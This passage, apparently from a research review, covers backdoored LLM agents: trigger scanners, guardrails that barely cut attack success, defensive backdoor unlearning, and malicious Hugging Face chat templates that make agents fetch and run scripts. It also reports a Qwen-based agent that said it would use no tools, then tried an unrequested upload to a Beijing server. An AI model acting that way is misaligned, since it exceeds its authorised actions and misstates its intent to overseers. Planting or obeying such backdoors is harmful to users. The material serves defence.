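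This is a fair warning about triggers that depend on meaning, but it doesn't test the scanner on the fixed triggers Microsoft designed it for. It also leaves out the later steps, which are meant to find a few useful fragments among many useless ones. The paper's own scoring method ranked the relevant text second out of 512, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. A defender who didn't know what to look for could easily have dismissed all three.

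A scanner may not need to reconstruct the original trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also made backdoored models produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If agents behaved the same way, a scanner would have many more chances to find a working trigger. But some substitutes might work only because the poisoning had weakened the model's safety training in general, and the trigger's position did matter in one of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents after clean training.

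Internal components that respond to a trigger may not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily change the output. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could produce French or German without a trigger.

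The researchers already knew the trigger and could compare triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests, so their method would be more useful for repairing a model after a scanner had found the trigger than for finding the trigger itself. They expect other backdoors to show the same separation between detecting a trigger and producing the behaviour. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in agents that recognised a trigger but did not carry out the payload.

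### Watching the agent at run time

Guardrails can also run alongside the agent and end a task when an observation or action looks dangerous. Boisvert and colleagues tested Granite Guardian in this role, along with LlamaFirewall, a set of filters for prompt injection, hidden characters and unsafe code. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Backdoored agent | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
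|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, direct poisoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WebArena, direct poisoning | 100 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| τ-Bench, environment poisoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WebArena, environment poisoning | 91.7 | 84.6 | 92.7 |

The largest reduction is about seven points, so these guardrails provide very little protection against these backdoors. False alarms were fairly rare, occurring in 0.3% to 3.2% of retail tasks in a separate set of τ-Bench tests with LlamaFirewall.

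LlamaFirewall appeared to do better in one test, lowering the attack success rate (ASR) from 55% to 37% for a 3-billion-parameter model that was poisoned on retail data and tested on airline tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's ASR was slightly higher with the guardrail than without it. A filter that recognised the trigger or the payload should have helped with both models, so the improvement may be partly chance.

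Another approach ignores the content of each action and looks for unusual patterns in the whole run. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, recorded 1,198 runs, half of them with simulated attacks, from agents built on six commercial and open-weight models. A program reduced each run to 51 numbers describing its timing, order of actions, tool use, and the amount of data going in and out. A standard classifier then learned to separate normal runs from attacked ones.

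The classifier was 92.7% accurate when training and test runs came from the same model, but only 49.2% accurate, no better than chance, on runs from the other five models. Several of the features that varied most between models were related to timing, so a delay that is suspicious in one model may be normal in another. Some of this variation may come from the servers rather than the models, since each provider ran its own hardware. Training on runs from all six models and including the model's identity as an input raised overall accuracy to 90.6%.

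Sanna simulated data poisoning by putting a few malicious examples in the agent's context, and the other attack used compromised tools. Despite the title, the experiment included no backdoors in weights, which Sanna explicitly leaves out of scope. The results show how well a classifier can recognise these two attacks. A fine-tuned agent that makes one extra tool call and then finishes the task normally might leave a much fainter pattern.

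The classifier must also be trained on examples of attacked runs, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't produce. If a detector trained on one model fails on another, it could also fail on the same model after fine-tuning, though Sanna didn't test that.

The base-rate problem is milder here than for Watch the Weights, but still serious. Sanna considers 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% are attacked. The classifier would catch 93 of the 100 attacks and raise about 703 false alarms, so 12% of alarms would be correct. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, as in the earlier example, about 1.3% of alarms would be correct. Such a low share might be acceptable if each alarm only prompted the user to confirm an action, but not if an analyst had to read every flagged session.

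### Installing a known backdoor and unlearning it

Defenders can't directly train a model to ignore a trigger they don't know. They can instead install a second backdoor with their own trigger and train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the first backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this for text models, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. Huang and colleagues tested a version of the idea, which they call decontamination, on agents.

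The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, in the AgentDyn test environment. Each experiment began by installing a backdoor, A, to represent the attacker's. The model was then fine-tuned on a defensive backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different payload. Finally, the model was trained to behave normally when B's trigger appeared, and then tested to see whether A still worked. The triggers were a location, a range of network addresses, a language, or a formal writing style.

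The table shows what happened to A in 115 experiments after the model had learned B, before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Experiments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's trigger no longer has a noticeable effect |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises A's trigger but has stopped carrying out A's payload |
| Partial | 10 | A falls between the other categories |
| Persistent | 15 | A's payload still appears in at least half of triggered trials |
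| B not installed | 15 | The defensive backdoor failed, so the experiment tests nothing |

These figures are counts, but the first four add up to 100, so they are also percentages of the experiments in which B was successfully installed. The abstract's statement that about 56% of backdoors disappeared "across 115 experiments" is slightly off, since 56 of 115 is 49%. Using 100 as the denominator is reasonable, because a defender who knows B's trigger can see that B was not installed and try again.

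In 8 of the 19 cases counted as rerouted, A's trigger set off B's payload at least half the time, so the attacker's trigger still worked but caused a different behavior. In the other 11, it did so less often or not at all. Huang and colleagues also found some rerouting among the backdoors they had counted as erased, where the agent no longer announced the trigger but still carried out B's payload. The true number of clean removals may therefore be a little below 56.

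Rerouting would be a particular problem for a defender who used a harmful payload for B. The researchers describe the defensive backdoor as having a harmless response, but in their experiments they drew both backdoors from the same list of harmful actions. A defender could choose a harmless action instead, such as writing a fixed phrase, though the results might not carry over exactly.

The clearest pattern was that A's own payload sometimes persisted when A and B used different types of trigger, but never when they used the same type, such as two locations or two languages. A defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger type, but could perhaps install several backdoors of different types in turn.

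This pattern may be partly due to the design of the experiment. The agents had learned to write a recognition phrase when they noticed a trigger, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. Learning B would then overwrite what followed the phrase for A. A real attacker would have no reason to use the defender's phrase or any other.

The source of the attacker's examples also affected how well backdoors survived defensive training. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived well, using trajectories from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the same defensive training erased four of them. Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can evidently differ a lot in how hard they are to remove.

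### What unlearning added

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of training the agent to unlearn backdoor B. They trained it either to do the user's task as if the trigger were not there, or to acknowledge the trigger, decline the harmful action and then do the task. B's payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained in 1% or 2% of trials in the other three.

The attack success rate of A, which the training never targeted, was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. The first method lowered task success by about four percentage points. The defender can therefore choose the first method, though with so few runs the difference between the two could be due to chance.

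These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how often unlearning removes a backdoor that was still working. In a disproportionate number of the 40 runs, learning B had already stopped A from working. A better estimate would include only models in which A still had a high ASR before unlearning.

It would also help to train some of the same models for equally long on clean trajectories, without B. Clean training alone removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, so further training of any kind may explain part of the effect here. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the second backdoor adds anything beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

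A defender also can't directly confirm that backdoor A is gone. They can check only backdoor B, and A can remain after B is gone. B's payload was absent or nearly absent in all 40 runs, but A still had an attack success rate of 5% or more in five of them.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker could install more than one backdoor in case the defender removes some. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors at once, then added a defensive backdoor as before. Across 78 combinations of an original and a defensive backdoor, the defensive one erased the original in 28 (36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one original backdoor. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or partial, not fully persistent.

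After the defensive backdoor was also unlearned, the attack success rate was below 5% in 19 of 21 combinations. The sample is small, as it was for the single backdoors, but the extra resistance did not seem to last through the second step.

When a defender had somehow discovered one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning that backdoor always removed it. In 52 of 60 cases (87%), it also reduced another backdoor in the same model to below 5%. This happened in 4 of 6 cases for models with two backdoors, all 18 cases for models with three, and 30 of 36 cases for models with four.

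The failures occurred mostly when the unlearned backdoor was triggered by network addresses. Unlearning it had much less effect on the other backdoors, and in one model a money-transfer backdoor with a French-language trigger kept an attack success rate of 100%. A defender who removes one backdoor can therefore expect to remove others by accident, but can't be sure of it.

### Traces inside the model

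Huang and colleagues looked for signs of the original backdoor in one decontaminated agent using the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state is promoting at each layer. The agent behaved normally when shown the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. The researchers interpret this as remaining awareness of the trigger.

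Before decontamination, the J-lens showed trigger-related words prominently even when the model read a harmless network address and behaved normally. These words may therefore show that the model once learned the backdoor, without showing that it has recognised the trigger in a particular input. They could still help with detection, since a defender might see them without knowing the trigger. However, the researchers adjusted the J-lens using the data that had created and removed the backdoor, which an outside defender wouldn't have.

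It is also unknown whether such traces matter in practice. Later fine-tuning might reactivate the backdoor more easily than it could create a new one, or the traces might fade. Testing this would require fine-tuning the decontaminated models once more.

### The limits of one 8B model

These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model in one test environment. Larger models might keep two backdoors more separate, which would make unlearning one less likely to affect the other. The triggers were in the agent's standing instructions or the user's request, so the experiments don't cover backdoors triggered by a web page or a file.

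The defensive training can also damage the agent. Average task success stayed close to the original model's, but in a separate test of seven backdoors, task success fell to 4% or less for two of them at the researchers' usual training setting. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so these drops might be due to chance. A defender would notice the damage in ordinary tests and could start again from the earlier checkpoint.

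The similarity between the two backdoors is a more serious limit. The defender is supposed to know nothing about the attacker's data, but the researchers made both backdoors with the same process, from the same collection of tasks and in the same format. This probably makes it easier for training on one to disturb the other. An experiment in which one team plants the backdoors and another tries to remove them, with its own data and no shared format, would show much better what a real defender could achieve.

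## Evidence from released models and agents in use

Researchers have implanted backdoors in laboratory agents many times, but seven web searches in late 2026 found no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a released checkpoint, or of anyone using a backdoor to exploit an agent in use. Two of the searches looked for backdoored weights in public repositories and none looked for exploited agents in general, so they could easily have missed a case that a company had reported as an ordinary data breach. Even a thorough search would find only attacks that somebody had noticed and traced to the weights, which is hard to do without knowing the trigger.

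The academic literature has a similar gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026. As real-world confirmation of attacks, it cites an espionage campaign run with AI and a flaw in a browser extension for Claude. Both concern agents' tools and add-ons, not backdoored weights. But the survey's search method leaves out most vendor advisories, red-team reports and conference talks, where a weight backdoor would probably be reported first.

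The lack of cases probably has less to do with cost than with attackers having simpler ways to use model repositories. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a demonstration in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100 in about an hour. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

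### Malicious files in model repositories

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it included a script that downloaded and ran a program for stealing data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a count that was probably inflated, and lists six more repositories with a similar script. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of a tool that monitors what model files do when they run, found four samples of real malware, one of which opened remote access to the computer. In these cases the harm came from code packaged with the model and did not depend on what the model had learned.

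Malicious chat templates are closer to backdoors. A chat template is a small program, distributed with a model, that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan checked for malicious templates and for programs appended to files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. It found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a Windows trojan. In the other three, which came from a separate uploader, the template added instructions for an agent with shell access to download and run a script when the user's message contained a trigger phrase.

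The template attack is a prompt injection distributed with the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, and a clean template removes it. An evaluator who saw only the tool calls would call it a backdoor, since it has a trigger and a payload and the model otherwise behaves normally. The number of victims is uncertain because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and the agent attack needs a user who gives the model shell access and happens to write the trigger phrase.

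Counts of malicious templates vary with what is included. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24. Its count includes templates that only suppress content or quietly change answers, while Düzgün counted only models that were still online. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* also examined templates on a large scale but excluded weights and training data. None of these scans would detect a backdoor learned in fine-tuning, so the figure of five models out of 3.27 million does not show how common such backdoors are.

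Scanners that examine the weights are less mature. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports results for one such scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. It is encouraging that no clean model was labelled "backdoored", but by the calculation used earlier for τ-Bench, 17 clean models are only enough to rule out false-alarm rates above about 16%. The researchers had also refined the scanner's rule on the same models. Because the scanner cleared none of the 22 models, a developer could for now use one like it to reject a model but not to approve one.

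### Trigger-like behaviour with no known attacker

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour that looked like a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to ChinaTechNews's *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), Cohere had asked an agent built on the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet.

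Nobody has shown that a trigger caused this. When Cohere re-ran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct rule, and such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of its actions. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere couldn't say whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The outside researchers in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* favour the training explanation. If Alibaba's training tasks routinely saved files to the company's servers, the model could have learned to do so by default.

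Cohere looked for the cause by giving the model the start of its own command and sampling hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an internal address that cloud servers use for configuration and credentials. Critics objected that this method steered the model towards the behaviour, and the percentages indeed don't measure how often it happens unprompted. However, the model made the original upload attempt without being given the start of a command. Cohere sells competing models, but it published its raw traces so that others could check them.

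The security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destination varied across the replays. This fits a habit picked up in training better than a payload designed to send data to one attacker. The evidence shows that the agent attempted an upload, but does not establish that it had a backdoor.

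Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder, showed a more regular pattern. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. The customer's nationality acts somewhat like a trigger, but a weak one compared with the planted trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, which increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. A model could also learn this association by accident. Testing other developers' models with the same pair of requests would help show whether the gap is unusual, but not whether anyone intended it.

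### What official evaluations measure

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests released models for "agent hijacking", its term for prompt injection through data that an agent reads. It found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In a later assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so the results apply to the checkpoints and not the company's online service. When given publicly known jailbreak prompts, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models.

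Anyone can exploit these weaknesses by writing the right text. A model can have them without having a backdoor, and a backdoored model could do well on the same tests if none of the prompts contained its trigger. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, measured its ability to develop software exploits, which is separate from both these weaknesses and backdoors.

An institute could adapt the hijacking tests to test for backdoors by keeping the tasks and tools and replacing the injected instructions with a wide range of harmless-looking candidate triggers. CAISI has used AgentDojo, and Huang and colleagues planted their agent backdoors in a modified version of the same benchmark.

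### Backdoors inside agent add-ons

An agent can also acquire a backdoor while its main model stays clean. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages that give an agent an extra function such as summarising text. Some skills contain their own small model. The attacker publishes a useful skill with a poisoned model inside, and the user installs it like any other skill.

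When the agent calls the skill, a program converts the request into a set of named arguments, x. The bundled model gives x a score p(x) between 0 and 1, and the skill compares the score with a threshold τ:

run the hidden payload if p(x) ≥ τ

run the normal function otherwise

The trigger is a combination of argument values that are ordinary on their own. Combinations of two or three values worked best. With one value, the model confused the trigger with normal requests, and with four or more, the trigger was too specific to learn reliably.

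Tie and colleagues trained eight models with between 494 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Averaged over eight skills, the attack success rate was between 97.5% and 99.5%, and clean versions of the models never ran the payload. A poison rate of 3% was enough for a 91.7% success rate. On one model, the special training loss they designed gave a success rate of 99.0%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary classification loss alone. The poisoned examples therefore accounted for most of the attack's success, as they did in attacks on an agent's main model.

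The backdoor sometimes activated by mistake. In the worst case, a skill ran the payload on 4.2% of requests that lacked the full trigger. Judging by the reported percentages, this was probably two of about 48 requests, some of which were written to resemble the trigger.

The researchers ran the experiments in a simulated environment, used a payload that only wrote a harmless marker file, and tested no defences. They argue that reading a skill's source code reveals little because the rule that activates the payload is in the model's weights, but this seems only partly right. The hidden branch is in the skill's code, so a reviewer could find it and ask why a summarising tool needs it, even without knowing what triggers it. Removing the skill removes the backdoor, but replacing the agent's main model would not.

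### How tested agents differ from agents in use

Let B mean that an agent has a backdoor, and let T, E and S mean, as before, that the trigger is present, the agent emits the payload, and the payload takes effect. The chance of harm in a given task is

P(B) · P(T | B) · P(E | B, T) · P(S | B, T, E)

In laboratory studies, researchers plant the backdoor and supply the trigger. This sets the first two factors to 1: the probability that a backdoor is present and the probability that its trigger appears. The attack success rate (ASR) is the product of the last two factors. For agents in use, the probability that a backdoor is present is unknown, and the probability that its trigger appears depends on the trigger and the agent's tasks.

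| | Agents in the experiments | Agents in use | Main effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Mostly 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Often much larger | Unclear |
| Weights | Open, so researchers could alter them | Open or closed | Closed weights leave outsiders fewer ways to plant a backdoor |
| Trigger | In every triggered trial | Possibly never | Lowers the chance of activation |
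| Tool permissions | Include what the payload needs | Vary with the user's settings | Limits the damage |
| Human approval | Agent runs unattended | Sometimes required | Limits the damage |
| Network | Payload's destination reachable or simulated | Sometimes restricted | Mostly limits the damage |

A rare trigger protects an occasional user much better than a busy service. Suppose a backdoor has an ASR of 90% and its trigger appears in one of every 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, has about a 48% chance of at least one successful attack in a year:

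1 − (1 − 0.00009)^7,300 ≈ 0.48

A company with 1,000 tasks a day should expect about 33 a year.

Restricting what an agent reads also lowers the chance that a trigger in a web page or outside document will activate a backdoor, but it doesn't block triggers in the date or the user's own request. Changing the harness may make a backdoor less likely to activate, as it did for Kerkoporta, but an attacker can train a backdoor for the harness most people use.

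Permissions, human approval and limits on outgoing network traffic act mostly after the model has produced the payload. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload but didn't make the model less likely to attempt it. Human approval depends on the user spotting one bad call among possibly hundreds, and it fails if that call looks like part of the task.

Closed weights protect users only partly. Users of a closed model don't risk downloading a stranger's altered copy, but they have to trust the provider's data and can't inspect the weights. Souly and colleagues planted a chat backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

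Open-weight models are already part of commercial products. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, with document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor. The report is a political document, but it supports the limited point that these models are not used only by hobbyists. Experiments on agents as large and complex as those in commercial products would be more informative about the risk than another test on a 7-billion-parameter model.

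### An acceptance test for a downloaded checkpoint

A developer who wants to use a downloaded checkpoint can test it before giving it real work. A reasonable test would have these steps:

1. Open the files on an isolated machine with no real credentials. Loading a model can itself run code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws, fixed in May 2026, that let a crafted repository do this despite a check meant to prevent it.
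2. Read the chat template and compare it with the original developer's. Pillar Security, a company that studies template attacks, points out that anyone who reads a template can see the conditions in it. Hugging Face's own scan may not help, since it raised no flags on a poisoned model that the researchers behind *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) uploaded.
3. Run the checkpoint in the actual harness, with the same instructions, tools and skills as in deployment, but with fake data and simulated outside servers.
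4. Run a trusted comparison model on the same tasks, ideally the base model from its original publisher. Use the same trusted template for both, so that any difference comes from the weights.
5. Vary the possible triggers. Change dates, places, languages, organisations, file names and writing styles, put them in requests as well as tool results, and include some late in long tasks.
6. Log every tool call with its arguments, including calls that fail or that the sandbox blocks. Compare destinations, files touched and commands between the two models, and don't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.
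7. Replay anything suspicious from the same starting point, and also from the beginning without prompting the model towards it.

The developer should decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as any attempt to contact a server that the task doesn't require and the comparison model never contacts. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to explain away an odd result in a model that performs well.

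The number of runs depends on how reliably the backdoor fires. To have a 95% chance of seeing a payload with success rate r at least once, the evaluator needs n runs with the right trigger, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

Among the coding backdoors whose rates Syros and colleagues averaged over unfamiliar repositories, the weakest had an r of 32.7%, so n is 8. For a backdoor that clean training had reduced to 2%, n is 149. The Qwen behaviour was even rarer, and a test of 10,000 actions would have had less than a 10% chance of showing it once.

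This testing assumes that the right trigger is among the candidates. If a trigger combines two words from a list of 1,000, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and testing each one eight times would take about 4 million runs. With three words, there are more than 166 million combinations. A checkpoint that passes has behaved acceptably under the conditions tested, but it could still have a backdoor. The result also doesn't cover versions that are later fine-tuned or quantized, so the developer should repeat the test on the exact version they deploy.

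An evaluator can get some idea of how much to trust a pass by having a colleague plant several backdoors in copies of the trusted model, without revealing the triggers, and then checking how many the procedure catches. A real attacker may choose something different, but a procedure that misses most of the colleague's backdoors is probably not very useful.

### Provenance and signing

A provenance record lists a checkpoint's origin, including its base model, training data and later changes, and who made them. Evaluators can use it to find the right comparison model for the acceptance test. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Without a record, an evaluator may not know which base model to use for the comparison.

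Signing protects the files. The publisher computes a hash of the checkpoint, signs the hash with a private key, and releases the signature. A user hashes their copy and checks the result against the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails.

Hashes also help track known bad files. After Düzgün's report, Hugging Face disabled all five malicious repositories. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available on November 29 on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Its hash matched exactly, so identifying it didn't require running it.

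A signature would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter if OpenAI had signed the real one and users had checked. Signatures help less with the many quantized models that third parties publish, because quantization changes the bytes and the original developer's signature no longer matches. The user then has to trust whoever made the new file.

Neither a signature nor an honest provenance record shows how a model behaves. An attacker can sign their own checkpoint. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on 100 poisoned trajectories would sign the backdoored model, and every copy would pass the signature check.
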